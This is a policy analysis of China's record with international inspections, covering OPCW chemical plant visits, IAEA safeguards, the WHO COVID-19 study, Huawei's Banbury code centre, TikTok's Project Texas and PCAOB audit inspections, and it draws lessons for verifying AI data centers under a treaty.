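The total of 701 slightly overstates China's willingness to be inspected, because about a quarter of its inspections concern chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in 1945. By April 2023, the OPCW had made 621 inspections in China, 475 under the Chemical Weapons Convention's (CWC) rules for industry and 146 at sites connected with these weapons, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023). The CWC makes Japan pay to destroy the weapons, and Japan has missed four deadlines. China has good reason to want inspectors at these sites, since they are checking Japan's work.

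*Build a community with shared security* (Tan, 2022), by China's ambassador to the OPCW, reports 593 "industrial inspections". That must be the total for all types of inspection, since the ministry counted only 475 industry inspections a year later.

China receives so many inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly because it has so many chemical plants. In 2016 it declared 1,347 facilities, 26 per cent of the world total, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, an annual report by 国家履行《禁止化学武器公约》工作办公室, the Chinese office that handles the treaty. But it received only 28 of that year's 241 industry inspections, about 12 per cent, because the treaty limits inspections of some types of plant. *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of the same report, lists seven inspections of Schedule 3 plants and 13 of plants making unlisted chemicals, which together reach the treaty's annual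 limit of 20 per country for those two types. The other eight were at Schedule 2 plants, which the limit doesn't cover.

A Chinese chemical plant therefore had roughly a 2 per cent chance of a visit that year. Even if no plant had been visited twice, 475 inspections would have reached only about a third of the 1,450 sites China declared in 2023. The record is better evidence about the Chinese government, which has accepted all of these visits, than about Chinese companies, most of which have probably never been inspected. Data center operators would be inspected much sooner, because under the same formula each site in a country with 40 declared data centers could have a one in eight chance of a visit each year.

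The American figures are lower. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles industry inspections, had reached its 100th by January 2009, about nine years after inspections began. The United States also has fewer companies in the system. A 2025 government notice estimated that 725 would file declaration forms, according to PolicyRisk, and not all of those would be open to inspection.

But the United States has accepted far more inspection of weapons. It finished destroying a large stockpile under OPCW inspection in July 2023, according to the OPCW (2025). China declared only some small former production facilities, which it has since destroyed under inspection, according to *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI.

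### How China prepares for a visit

Seventeen government departments jointly oversee how China carries out the treaty, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does the daily work. Provinces have their own offices, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. In 2016 inspectors made 28 visits to plants in ten provinces and province-level cities, and nine of the visits were in Jiangsu.

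Chinese officials train companies well before inspections. In 2016 they held a practice inspection in Xinjiang, although none of that year's industry inspections took place there. In 2019 they published a catalogue of about 9,000 chemicals, cross-checked with the OPCW, to help companies work out what they had to declare.

The United States also prepares its companies for inspections. BIS publishes a handbook and a list of lessons from earlier inspections, and each plant writes its own opening briefing. Careful rehearsal at a Chinese plant is therefore not evidence that anyone is hiding something.

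It is harder to know how frankly the companies answer questions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that every inspection has confirmed China's compliance, but the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential. The published totals also don't separate state-owned plants from private ones, so they can't show whether ownership makes a difference.

China could use much of this system for AI, since the same ministry already supervises telecom companies through a branch in every province. But officials in those branches might be unwilling to press a state-owned operator like China Mobile for its missing job logs, and Beijing would have to do it instead. NTI suggests that local officials may be similarly unwilling to enforce export controls on powerful state-owned enterprises.

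Inspections can lapse easily, as they did during the pandemic. China received 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, according to a position paper it submitted to an OPCW review conference (China, 2023). That averages 15 a year, about half the number in 2016. In early 2022 China and the OPCW agreed on temporary arrangements, and 15 inspections followed that year. China opened five temporary points of entry for them and received some teams during public holidays. Travel restrictions had disrupted inspections in many countries, so the drop is weak evidence about China's willingness to accept them. But a two-year gap could do more harm to inspections of AI firms, because a data center's logs may not be kept that long, while a chemical plant would still be there to inspect.

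### What China asks for in return

In its position paper, China asks the OPCW not to place additional burdens on industry, to interrupt production as little as possible, and to simplify the procedure when inspectors visit several plants on one trip. It also wants fewer return visits to plants that handle a group of chemicals connected with flame retardants. These plants now make up 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities, and China thinks many of them pose little risk.

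China would also like inspectors to spend more time in other countries. The OPCW expects the number of countries with uninspected plants in the "other chemical production" category to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate inspections on those that remain. China proposed treating a plant as uninspected if its first inspection was long enough ago, which would make more countries eligible for selection again.

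Any country with 1,450 declared sites would probably make similar requests, and some of China's requests would improve the inspections. For example, China suggested that return visits focus on plants where inspectors had previously reported an uncertainty.

China's request for less "arbitrary discretion when evaluating inspection outcomes" would cause more trouble in an AI treaty. China wants the OPCW's staff to follow standard criteria and to get member states' approval for any temporary measures. Inspectors at a data center might have to judge whether a software fault caused a gap in the job logs or the company had concealed a training run. If Chinese negotiators insisted on a checklist, a company could hand over every record on it without explaining the gap.

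### American doubts about China's compliance

The US government has at times believed that China was violating the chemical weapons treaty while accepting inspections under it. According to NTI, the State Department concluded in its compliance report for 2001 that China had an active offensive chemical weapons research programme and possibly a secret stockpile. By 2005 it was no longer sure about the research. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had fully declared its past activities.

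The 2010 report also mentioned a Chinese pharmaceutical factory that had spilled nitrogen mustard, a blister agent. China should have declared the chemical even if the factory made it only briefly while producing something else. The omission looks more like a company failing to report than a weapons programme, but inspectors can't visit a site nobody has declared. In 2011 the State Department decided that China's account of its old weapons programme was accurate after all.

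In April 2022, the State Department accused four countries of failing to uphold the treaty, but China was not among them (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). The doubts returned in a different form in 2025, when the department said that China appeared to be violating the treaty through research on toxins and drug-based agents (The Washington Times, 2025).

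Routine inspections could not have settled most of these accusations. An inspector checking the records at a declared pesticide plant learns nothing about research in an undeclared military laboratory, so China's clean record at its plants doesn't disprove the American charge. China has never had a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether it would honour its treaty obligation to admit inspectors to a site where another government had accused it of cheating.

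### The nuclear facilities on China's list

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed a safeguards agreement with it in 1988. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the 30 facilities China has submitted for safeguards include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a production line for reactor fuel. In March 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, nearly seven years before the United States.

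China's safeguards commitments prove less than similar commitments from Japan or Germany. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, so inspectors can check whether the figures for the whole country add up and look for material the government left out. The treaty doesn't require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including China, which make voluntary offers instead. Each government decides which facilities to list and can remove them later, and the IAEA, which has limited money, inspects only some of those listed.

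Inspectors may thus confirm that no uranium has gone missing from a Chinese enrichment plant on the list, but they can't tell what happens at unlisted plants, and China openly makes nuclear weapons. A voluntary offer of ten data centers for inspection would have the same weakness, because a secret training run could take place at another one.

The American arrangement is also a voluntary offer. President Lyndon Johnson made it in 1967, largely to reassure allies such as West Germany, whose companies feared that inspections would expose their secrets while their American competitors avoided inspection. It has the same national security exclusion as the American Additional Protocol. The American list has included more than 200 sites, though the IAEA has inspected only a few at a time. China's list is shorter partly because its nuclear industry was much smaller for most of this period. China's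 Additional Protocol is also narrower, and mainly covers its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Neither country has accepted the inspections it expects of countries without nuclear weapons, but the United States has offered more than China.

China has nonetheless been a useful partner to the IAEA on technical questions. When the agency selected a new type of Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, they worked out together how to apply safeguards to it. China objects to general verification templates, but it helped develop a method for this particular plant under an agreement it had already signed. Researchers who want to test ways of inspecting data centers in China might do better to propose a trial at one site than a universal standard.

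### The Covid-19 study that China refused

The WHO can't send investigators into a country without its government's consent. In April 2020, Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the WHO powers like those of weapons inspectors. China objected strongly to Australia's campaign for an inquiry, and the WHO never received such powers.

After months of negotiation over its terms, China agreed to a joint study of COVID-19's origins. A team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts worked in Wuhan in January and February 2021. They visited the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped, and spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The international experts asked for the raw data on 174 early cases, but Chinese officials, citing patients' privacy, gave them only summaries. Inspectors at a data center could easily also be let into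 the building but refused the records they most want.

In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its study into the origins of COVID-19, which would include audits of laboratories in the Wuhan area. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan within a week and called it arrogant towards science. By then the US government was openly investigating whether the virus had escaped from a Wuhan laboratory, so an audit would have looked to the Chinese government like a search for evidence against it. In 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not provided the early genetic sequences and laboratory records the group had requested.

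In August 2021, China's ambassador in Geneva asked the WHO to investigate Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland, and the US did not invite investigators in. China's accusation about Fort Detrick had much less evidence behind it than the questions about Wuhan, where the outbreak began, but both governments responded the same way.

### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Inspection or meeting | Treaty obligation | Other countries accept the same | China under suspicion | Military site | China's response |
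|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW visits to chemical plants | Yes | Yes | No | No | Accepted |
| OPCW visit to a military laboratory, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted |
| IAEA visits to listed nuclear facilities | By voluntary agreement | Yes | No | No | Accepted |
| First WHO study in Wuhan, 2021 | No | No | Partly | Disputed | Accepted, with limited data |
| WHO laboratory audits, 2021 | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Refused |
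| US-China meeting on biological weapons, 2020 | No right to inspect | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Did not attend |

China does not always keep inspectors out of sites that do military work. The laboratory in the second row belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of China's Academy of Military Sciences. The CWC lets each country run one small facility to make the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as defence research, as long as inspectors can visit it. The OPCW made what China calls a "technical visit" there in June 2019. China could conceivably admit inspectors to a data center with military customers on similar terms, if a treaty named such sites in advance and every country had to open its own to inspectors.

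China has accepted inspection without a binding obligation. It volunteered its nuclear facilities and agreed to the first WHO study, but in both cases it negotiated the terms before anyone arrived.

The explanation that best fits the pattern is that China resists inspections prompted by suspicion. In 2020 American officials arranged a video meeting to discuss their concerns about Chinese biological weapons work. The Chinese side did not appear, citing unspecified technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021). The meeting involved no inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. China even opposes investigations that assign blame to other countries. It voted against the OPCW budget five years in a row because the budget paid for investigators to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not provide for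 such a team. The search of the Yinhe is a partial exception, because China was under suspicion and eventually agreed to it.

Six cases can't prove that suspicion caused China's refusals. Each time China refused, it also had no treaty obligation to admit inspectors, and no other country was accepting the same inspection. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would separate these explanations, because China would be under suspicion but bound by a rule that applies to every member. Until one takes place, China's record supports a fairly confident forecast only for routine visits to declared data centers. China would probably accept those visits if it had joined a treaty that also required them of the United States. Wuhan is the closest precedent for a surprise visit to an undeclared site.

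## Huawei's code evaluation centre and TikTok's Project Texas

Two Chinese companies have offered foreign governments far deeper access than the OPCW gets at a chemical plant. From 2010, Huawei let security-cleared staff in Britain read the source code of its telecom equipment. A decade later TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance, offered to run its American service on the servers of a US company, Oracle, which would inspect the code. Both companies wanted to stay in a market whose government distrusted them. They negotiated the terms themselves, so these cases are better evidence of how companies behave than China's record at chemical plants is.

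### Huawei's centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. British phone companies were using Huawei equipment in important networks, and the government wanted to know how risky it was. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so Huawei was paying the people who looked for flaws in its products.

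The government decided who could work at the centre. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), every employee needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored the clearances. They typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff.

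The NCSC also approved the centre's yearly work programme. In 2020 the staff produced 30 reports, although the pandemic limited their time in the secure building. Twenty-four each covered a single Huawei product, five covered how a phone company had combined several products in its network, and one assessed software quality.

In 2014 the government added an oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audit for 2020 found that it could, but noted that Huawei had been late in renewing the letter that gave the centre's director control over money and hiring, and had delivered six of nine pieces of requested hardware late. The board concluded that the late deliveries had not affected the centre's work. It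 was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

Huawei didn't have to refuse the inspectors anything to cause these problems. An AI company could slow an inspection in the same way, and inspectors might struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

### Binary equivalence

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into binary, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Reading a phone mast's source code is of little use if the mast runs a binary made from different code.

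The test for this is called binary equivalence. The centre compiles the source code Huawei supplied and compares the result with the binary installed in British networks. If they match, the code the staff reviewed is the code in use. If they differ, Huawei has to explain the differences, some of which may be harmless, such as a date that the compiler inserts. The test requires a repeatable build, in which the same source code produces the same binary each time.

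In 2018 the NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have repeatable builds and the centre to be able to show "routinely" that the code it inspected matched the software in use, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Eight years after the centre opened, Huawei was still far from meeting that standard. The staff had read a great deal of code but could not prove that British networks were running it. By the end of 2020 Huawei had met the standard for eight product builds, as the NCSC had expected, and had promised to meet it for all official releases sold to British phone companies from that December.

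A company would fail the test if it swapped in secret code, but also if it kept poor records of how it built its software. Until a product passes, inspectors can't rule out either explanation.

AI inspectors would have the same problem if a developer showed them training code and claimed it had produced a particular model. The nearest equivalent to the centre's test would be to re-run part of the training job. An exact match would be harder to get, because chips working in parallel may add up numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the result. Inspectors and companies would have to agree in advance on how closely the two results must match.

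### What the staff found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board downgraded this to "limited assurance". Its *Annual Report 2019* found no material progress on the problems from the previous year, and its *Annual Report 2020* found only limited progress and kept the same level of assurance.

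The main problem was careless engineering. The 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence, but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). That year the centre also found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line network equipment, caused by particularly poor code.

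Another fault was Huawei's use of another company's old operating system, whose mainstream support ended in 2020. In 2018 the board and the phone companies said that relying on it for long was unacceptable. By the end of 2019, 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards had new software or had been replaced. Huawei and the phone companies dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter to fix.

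Huawei cooperated fairly well with all this, but it could repair individual faults much faster than it could change how it wrote software. It fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020 and rewrote some of the worst code. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* described a programme to improve the company's software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The board, including its Huawei member, unanimously approved the 2021 report, which found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020.

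IT World Canada pointed out that the board did not consider whether Beijing could put pressure on Huawei. A code review could not have settled that question. It can show what equipment does today, but a government that controlled the manufacturer could change the equipment's behaviour with a later update.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks

In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the British government still allowed phone companies to use Huawei equipment under restrictions. One condition was that the centre keep operating.

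In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules, making it harder for Huawei to get chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) feared that neither it nor Huawei's evaluation centre could then provide enough assurance about some Huawei products. On 14 July the British government barred phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

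The timing suggests that the American rules mattered more than anything the staff in Banbury had found. The Trump administration had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

American sanctions also affected the centre directly. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre, on a list of companies that cannot freely buy American technology. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited. Huawei owned the new company indirectly, but the company was not on the list.

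The board's reports then stopped appearing. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, reported that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* said the centre was still working in Banbury, but it was unclear whether the board was still writing reports. The government had indicated by 2021 that Huawei equipment could remain in British networks only under a plan that included the centre's work. Under that policy, the centre should be needed until the phone companies have removed the equipment, but without the reports the public can't tell whether Huawei's code has improved.

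### What TikTok offered the United States

TikTok's trouble in the United States began with ByteDance's purchase of another video app, Musical.ly. In August 2020 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews such purchases, concluded that TikTok could not do enough to address the committee's national security concerns. Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service. TikTok challenged the order in court, and in February 2021 the case paused while the two sides looked for an alternative.

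TikTok and the U.S. government negotiated for about a year and a half. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). In August 2022 TikTok sent the government its last draft of a national security agreement. TikTok told the court that the draft was 90 pages long and that the company had spent more than $2 billion on protections known as Project Texas.

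Under the plan, a separate subsidiary would manage the American service and its users' data. The US government would approve the subsidiary's main managers. Oracle would host the service and inspect its source code, including the recommendation engine, the software that chooses which videos each person sees. If TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data, the government could order it to shut down the American service temporarily.

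TikTok did some of this without waiting for an agreement, creating the subsidiary and moving the American service to Oracle's cloud. That was generous given that the company had no guarantee it could keep operating, but it left TikTok with less to offer when the government asked for more.

### Why the government turned the plan down

In March 2023 a Treasury official told TikTok that senior officials considered the draft insufficient, according to TikTok's account in Fortune (2024). He said that ByteDance would have to sell TikTok and that the source code would have to leave China.

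The amount of code was one difficulty. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, told the court that ByteDance had put the code at 2 billion lines (Complete Music Update, 2024). By his figures, that was about 40 times as much as the Windows operating system. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code didn't change, but ByteDance updated it regularly. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for its first review.

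TikTok's witnesses answered the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) on each of its main objections:

| The government's objection | TikTok's answer |
|---|---|
| Oracle could not fully review so much code | Oracle could start with the riskiest code, use automated tools on the rest and check every change |
| Some data on American users would still reach China | The exceptions were narrow, and identifiers such as phone numbers would be scrambled |
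| The government could shut the service down only for listed violations | No comparable agreement had given the government so much power |
| ByteDance might not comply in good faith | Outside monitors exist for companies that the government doesn't trust |

TikTok also had a strong complaint about the negotiations. William Farrell, the security officer of TikTok's US subsidiary, said that the government had promised further comments on the draft but never sent them. TikTok asked for meetings with senior officials in December 2022 and February 2023 but didn't get them. Farrell also said that officials had never told TikTok they considered the shutdown power too narrow, and that the company would have discussed changing it.

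TikTok's witnesses were right that nobody can review software perfectly. Steven Weber, one of its experts, pointed out that the government didn't demand perfect review from American companies with engineers in China. But officials had a better argument, that Beijing could still influence the service through its commercial features even if Oracle checked every line of code. ByteDance's engineers would also continue to write the code, and its executives would still direct much of the business.

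Weber's example of outside monitoring, ZTE, was less reassuring than he suggested. The Chinese telecom company pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking American sanctions and accepted a monitor. In 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied to the department about punishing the employees involved.

The Express Tribune reported that the US government had no information that China had obtained American users' data. But former employees had disclosed that TikTok staff shared such data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access, which gave the government some reason to doubt ByteDance's controls. An AI company with a record of similar lapses would find it harder to persuade inspectors that a gap in its logs was an accident.

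### The courts and the joint venture

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States, starting on 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the draft security agreement would protect the country with less harm to free speech than the law would. On 6 December 2024, all three judges at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the law. They had "no doubt" that the agreement would reduce the risk to some extent, but held that the government should judge whether that was enough. They also thought a power to shut down a major communications platform could itself threaten free speech.

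The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, without dissent. TikTok went offline in the United States for part of a day. Trump, who returned to office on 20 January, then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale.

In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American service. Oracle is one of its main investors. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent stake at which the 2024 law treats a company as under foreign control. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which may train it on American users' data, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok’s Journey to the West*. The article says it is unclear whether this differs meaningfully from the earlier arrangement.

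The 2024 law requires a sale to rule out "any cooperation" with ByteDance on operating the algorithm. The president decides whether a sale meets that requirement, and Trump decided that this one did. Checking ByteDance's code was still a technical problem, but once Americans held most of the shares, the government accepted an arrangement similar in many ways to one it had called impossible to monitor. How much checking it considered enough evidently depended on who owned the company.

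### Where Beijing stepped in

Beijing had limited what ByteDance could sell. In August 2020, weeks after Trump began trying to force a sale, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed a government licence to hand over TikTok's algorithm. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) slightly overstated this restriction when it told the appeals court in July 2024 that China had forbidden the algorithm's export. The Chinese government also lobbied Congress against the 2024 law.

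Yet these controls evidently didn't stop Oracle from examining the code. TikTok told the court that Oracle had full access, and the American version of the recommendation engine ran on Oracle's servers in the United States. There is also no public sign that Beijing tried to prevent Huawei's source code from being inspected in Banbury. In TikTok's case, Beijing seems to have objected more to foreigners owning the technology than to them seeing or using it.

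If Beijing treated AI the same way, it might let inspectors read a developer's training code on site but require an export licence before they took a copy. But Oracle was TikTok's contractor, and a recommendation algorithm is less sensitive than the method behind a leading AI model, so Chinese officials could well be stricter about foreign inspectors in Alibaba's Hangzhou offices.

### Whether opening up paid

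A Chinese executive could easily conclude from these cases that accepting inspection doesn't protect a company's access to foreign markets. Huawei showed Britain its source code for ten years, and Britain then excluded it from the country's 5G networks. TikTok spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas, and ByteDance still had to give up most of its American business. A cloud company might expect a similar outcome even if it opened its data centers to inspectors.

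The inspections found that Huawei's code was poor, and British networks became safer when the company fixed the faults. Huawei also benefited, since it sold equipment in Britain for most of a decade under an arrangement that made the government more comfortable with the company. The Project Texas negotiations showed how little assurance a code review could provide when TikTok's code was so large and changed so often.

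Neither Huawei nor TikTok could fix the problem that finally made it lose its position. Huawei could rewrite bad code but couldn't lift American sanctions, and TikTok couldn't end its Chinese ownership without a sale. If governments want companies to cooperate with AI inspections, they should specify beforehand what a company that passes will be allowed to keep.

Both companies accepted scrutiny outside China, under threat of losing valuable customers. Alibaba would have no such reason to let inspectors into a data center in Hangzhou that serves Chinese customers. It might cooperate because Beijing told it to, but Huawei's behaviour in Banbury is weak evidence that it would be as forthcoming. The staff in Banbury also worked on British soil and held British security clearances, whereas Chinese officials would escort inspectors in Hangzhou.

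American companies have made similar concessions to stay in China. In 2018 Apple handed storage of its mainland Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The arrangement resembles Oracle's hosting of TikTok more than Huawei's centre, since it covers users' data and doesn't give Chinese officials a right to inspect Apple's source code. Apple still accepted a level of local control that it would probably have resisted in a less valuable market. The value of the market may explain these companies' choices better than their nationality.

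## US regulators inside China: company audits and export checks

Huawei and TikTok opened their code to outsiders in Britain and the United States. American regulators have also tried to check private Chinese companies inside China, where the government can keep them out. For years it kept out US audit inspectors. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 Beijing let the inspectors read those companies' audit files. That October the US government made a similar threat over export checks, and Chinese officials soon arranged visits they had long delayed.

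### Why the audit files stayed closed

A company that sells shares in the United States must hire an auditor to check its accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Its inspectors pick an audit and read the working papers, which are the contracts, bank confirmations and notes that the auditor relied on before signing. They inspect the accounting firm, but the papers describe the client's business in detail.

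The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022). Chinese authorities obstructed it, partly by citing state secrets laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that restricted access further. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon decided that China wasn't allowing enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

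The accounting firms could not have ended the stalemate by being more cooperative, because obeying one government meant disobeying the other. Sassi, Hung and Leung (2022), in *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection*, trace the stalemate to 2012, when US regulators brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest firms for withholding working papers. The affiliates argued that Chinese law left them no choice. In January 2014 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred four of the affiliates from auditing US-listed companies for six months. They appealed, and a year later settled for $500,000 each.

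In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. It said Chinese authorities had insisted on an agreement before giving any access, then taken positions that kept the two sides from completing one or carrying it out. The CSRC replied that this account did not objectively reflect China's efforts, according to a report on the website of China's State Council.

### The threat of delisting

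The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 shifted the penalty for blocked inspections from the accounting firms to their clients. If the PCAOB found for three years running that a foreign government was blocking its inspections, the SEC would have to ban trading in the companies that used the affected auditors. The first finding came in 2021, so the bans could begin in early 2024. The Congressional Research Service counted about 200 Chinese companies on American exchanges, worth about $1.3 trillion. By mid-December 2022 the SEC had identified 172 companies that used the affected auditors, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Quartz's *The US accounting watchdog’s milestone ends uncertainty over Chinese firms’ stock market*.

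Alibaba could do little except prepare for a possible delisting in New York. In July 2022, days before the SEC put it on the list, it announced plans for a primary listing in Hong Kong, which would give its investors somewhere else to trade.

Beijing also reduced its exposure to delisting. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had already removed China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom in 2021, because an order by Trump barred investment in companies that Washington linked to the Chinese military. Huawei and DeepSeek had never listed there. Of the companies most likely to face an AI inspection, only Alibaba and Baidu could still be threatened with delisting.

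On 26 August 2022, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a protocol with the PCAOB.

### What the protocol allows

Neither government published the text, and their descriptions of it differed. The American column below draws on two SEC documents, *Statement of Protocol* and *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. The Chinese column draws on the Congressional Research Service's comparison and a CSRC interview reprinted by Mondo Visione as *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress In China-U.S* (2022).

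| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the audits | The PCAOB alone | The two sides plan inspections together |
| How inspectors get the papers | They see complete papers on request | The Chinese regulator obtains the papers and passes them on |
| Who attends interviews | The PCAOB can question anyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
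| What the auditor may hide | Nothing, though some data is "view only" | Personal and some other data gets special treatment |
| What inspectors may take away | Any information they need, including restricted data | Transfers must comply with Chinese data and privacy laws |

Some of these differences may be only a matter of emphasis. If inspectors read personal data under "view only" rules, US officials can call the data unredacted while Chinese officials say it received special treatment. The presence of Chinese officials at interviews matters more, because an accountant may be less willing to volunteer an awkward fact in front of his own government.

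A company can also keep a secret out of the audit file. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) notes that China's draft rules made listed companies mainly responsible for protecting sensitive information. The law firm expected companies to decide whether material contained state secrets when they gave it to their auditors. The final rules, in force since March 2023, kept that responsibility with the companies. The PCAOB could therefore read the whole file without seeing the most sensitive document. Similarly, a cloud company could leave a sensitive customer out of its job log before handing over the full log.

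### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. It inspected two accounting firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and reviewed four audits at each.

The board treated the visit as a test of China's promises, according to its December *FACT SHEET* (2022). It chose from the kinds of audit that Chinese authorities had previously refused to show it, such as those of large state-owned companies. It first selected five audits, then two more, one at each firm, on which the firm had assisted another auditor. It picked the eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. Inspectors of AI firms would want the same freedom to ask for another week of job logs after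 reading the first, since a company can prepare any file it knows they will ask for.

The inspectors read thousands of pages. They asked for documents to take away in two batches, one halfway through, so that they would find out early if China was going to miss its deadlines. China met both deadlines, and the CSRC produced the witnesses on the dates the PCAOB had proposed.

The PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities had not withheld or redacted anything. Accountants quoted anonymously in the South China Morning Post's *PwC Hong Kong, KPMG China are first firms to host US regulator* had expected auditors to black out addresses, factory names and personal details before bringing files to Hong Kong. The PCAOB's account is more reliable because its staff had read the files, while the accountants were predicting what would happen. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, was careful to say that China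 had passed the test "at least in 2022" (quoted in CCH, 2022).

Alibaba's audit was probably among the eight, though the PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it reviews. Zhu (2022), in *Exclusive-U.S. regulators to vet Alibaba, JD.com, other Chinese firms' audits*, cited unnamed people who said that Alibaba, JD.com and Yum China were in the first batch. Accounting Today's *Alibaba, Netease picked in first batch for U.S. audit reviews* also named Alibaba. The PCAOB inspected Alibaba's auditor, PwC, that autumn but did not inspect JD.com's auditor, Deloitte, so either Zhu's sources were wrong about at least one company or the plan changed.

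In seven of the eight audits, the inspectors found that the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These were all four of KPMG Huazhen's audits and three of PwC's. The problems at KPMG included poor support for the firm's opinions on revenue, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB finds ‘unacceptable’ deficiency rates in first China/Hong Kong inspections*. The PCAOB said it had found similar problems in first inspections elsewhere. The findings suggest that the access was real, because inspectors who saw only carefully prepared files would probably have found less, but they don't prove that any client's accounts were false.

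### Whether the access has lasted

The PCAOB withdrew its finding against China in December 2022. That month, Congress shortened the delisting deadline from three years to two, which gave Beijing less time to stall if it stopped cooperating.

Inspections have continued since. The two firms inspected in 2022 audited 40 per cent of the relevant market, measured by the value of their clients, and the board expected its inspections to cover 99 per cent by the end of 2023. The board has also punished auditors. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

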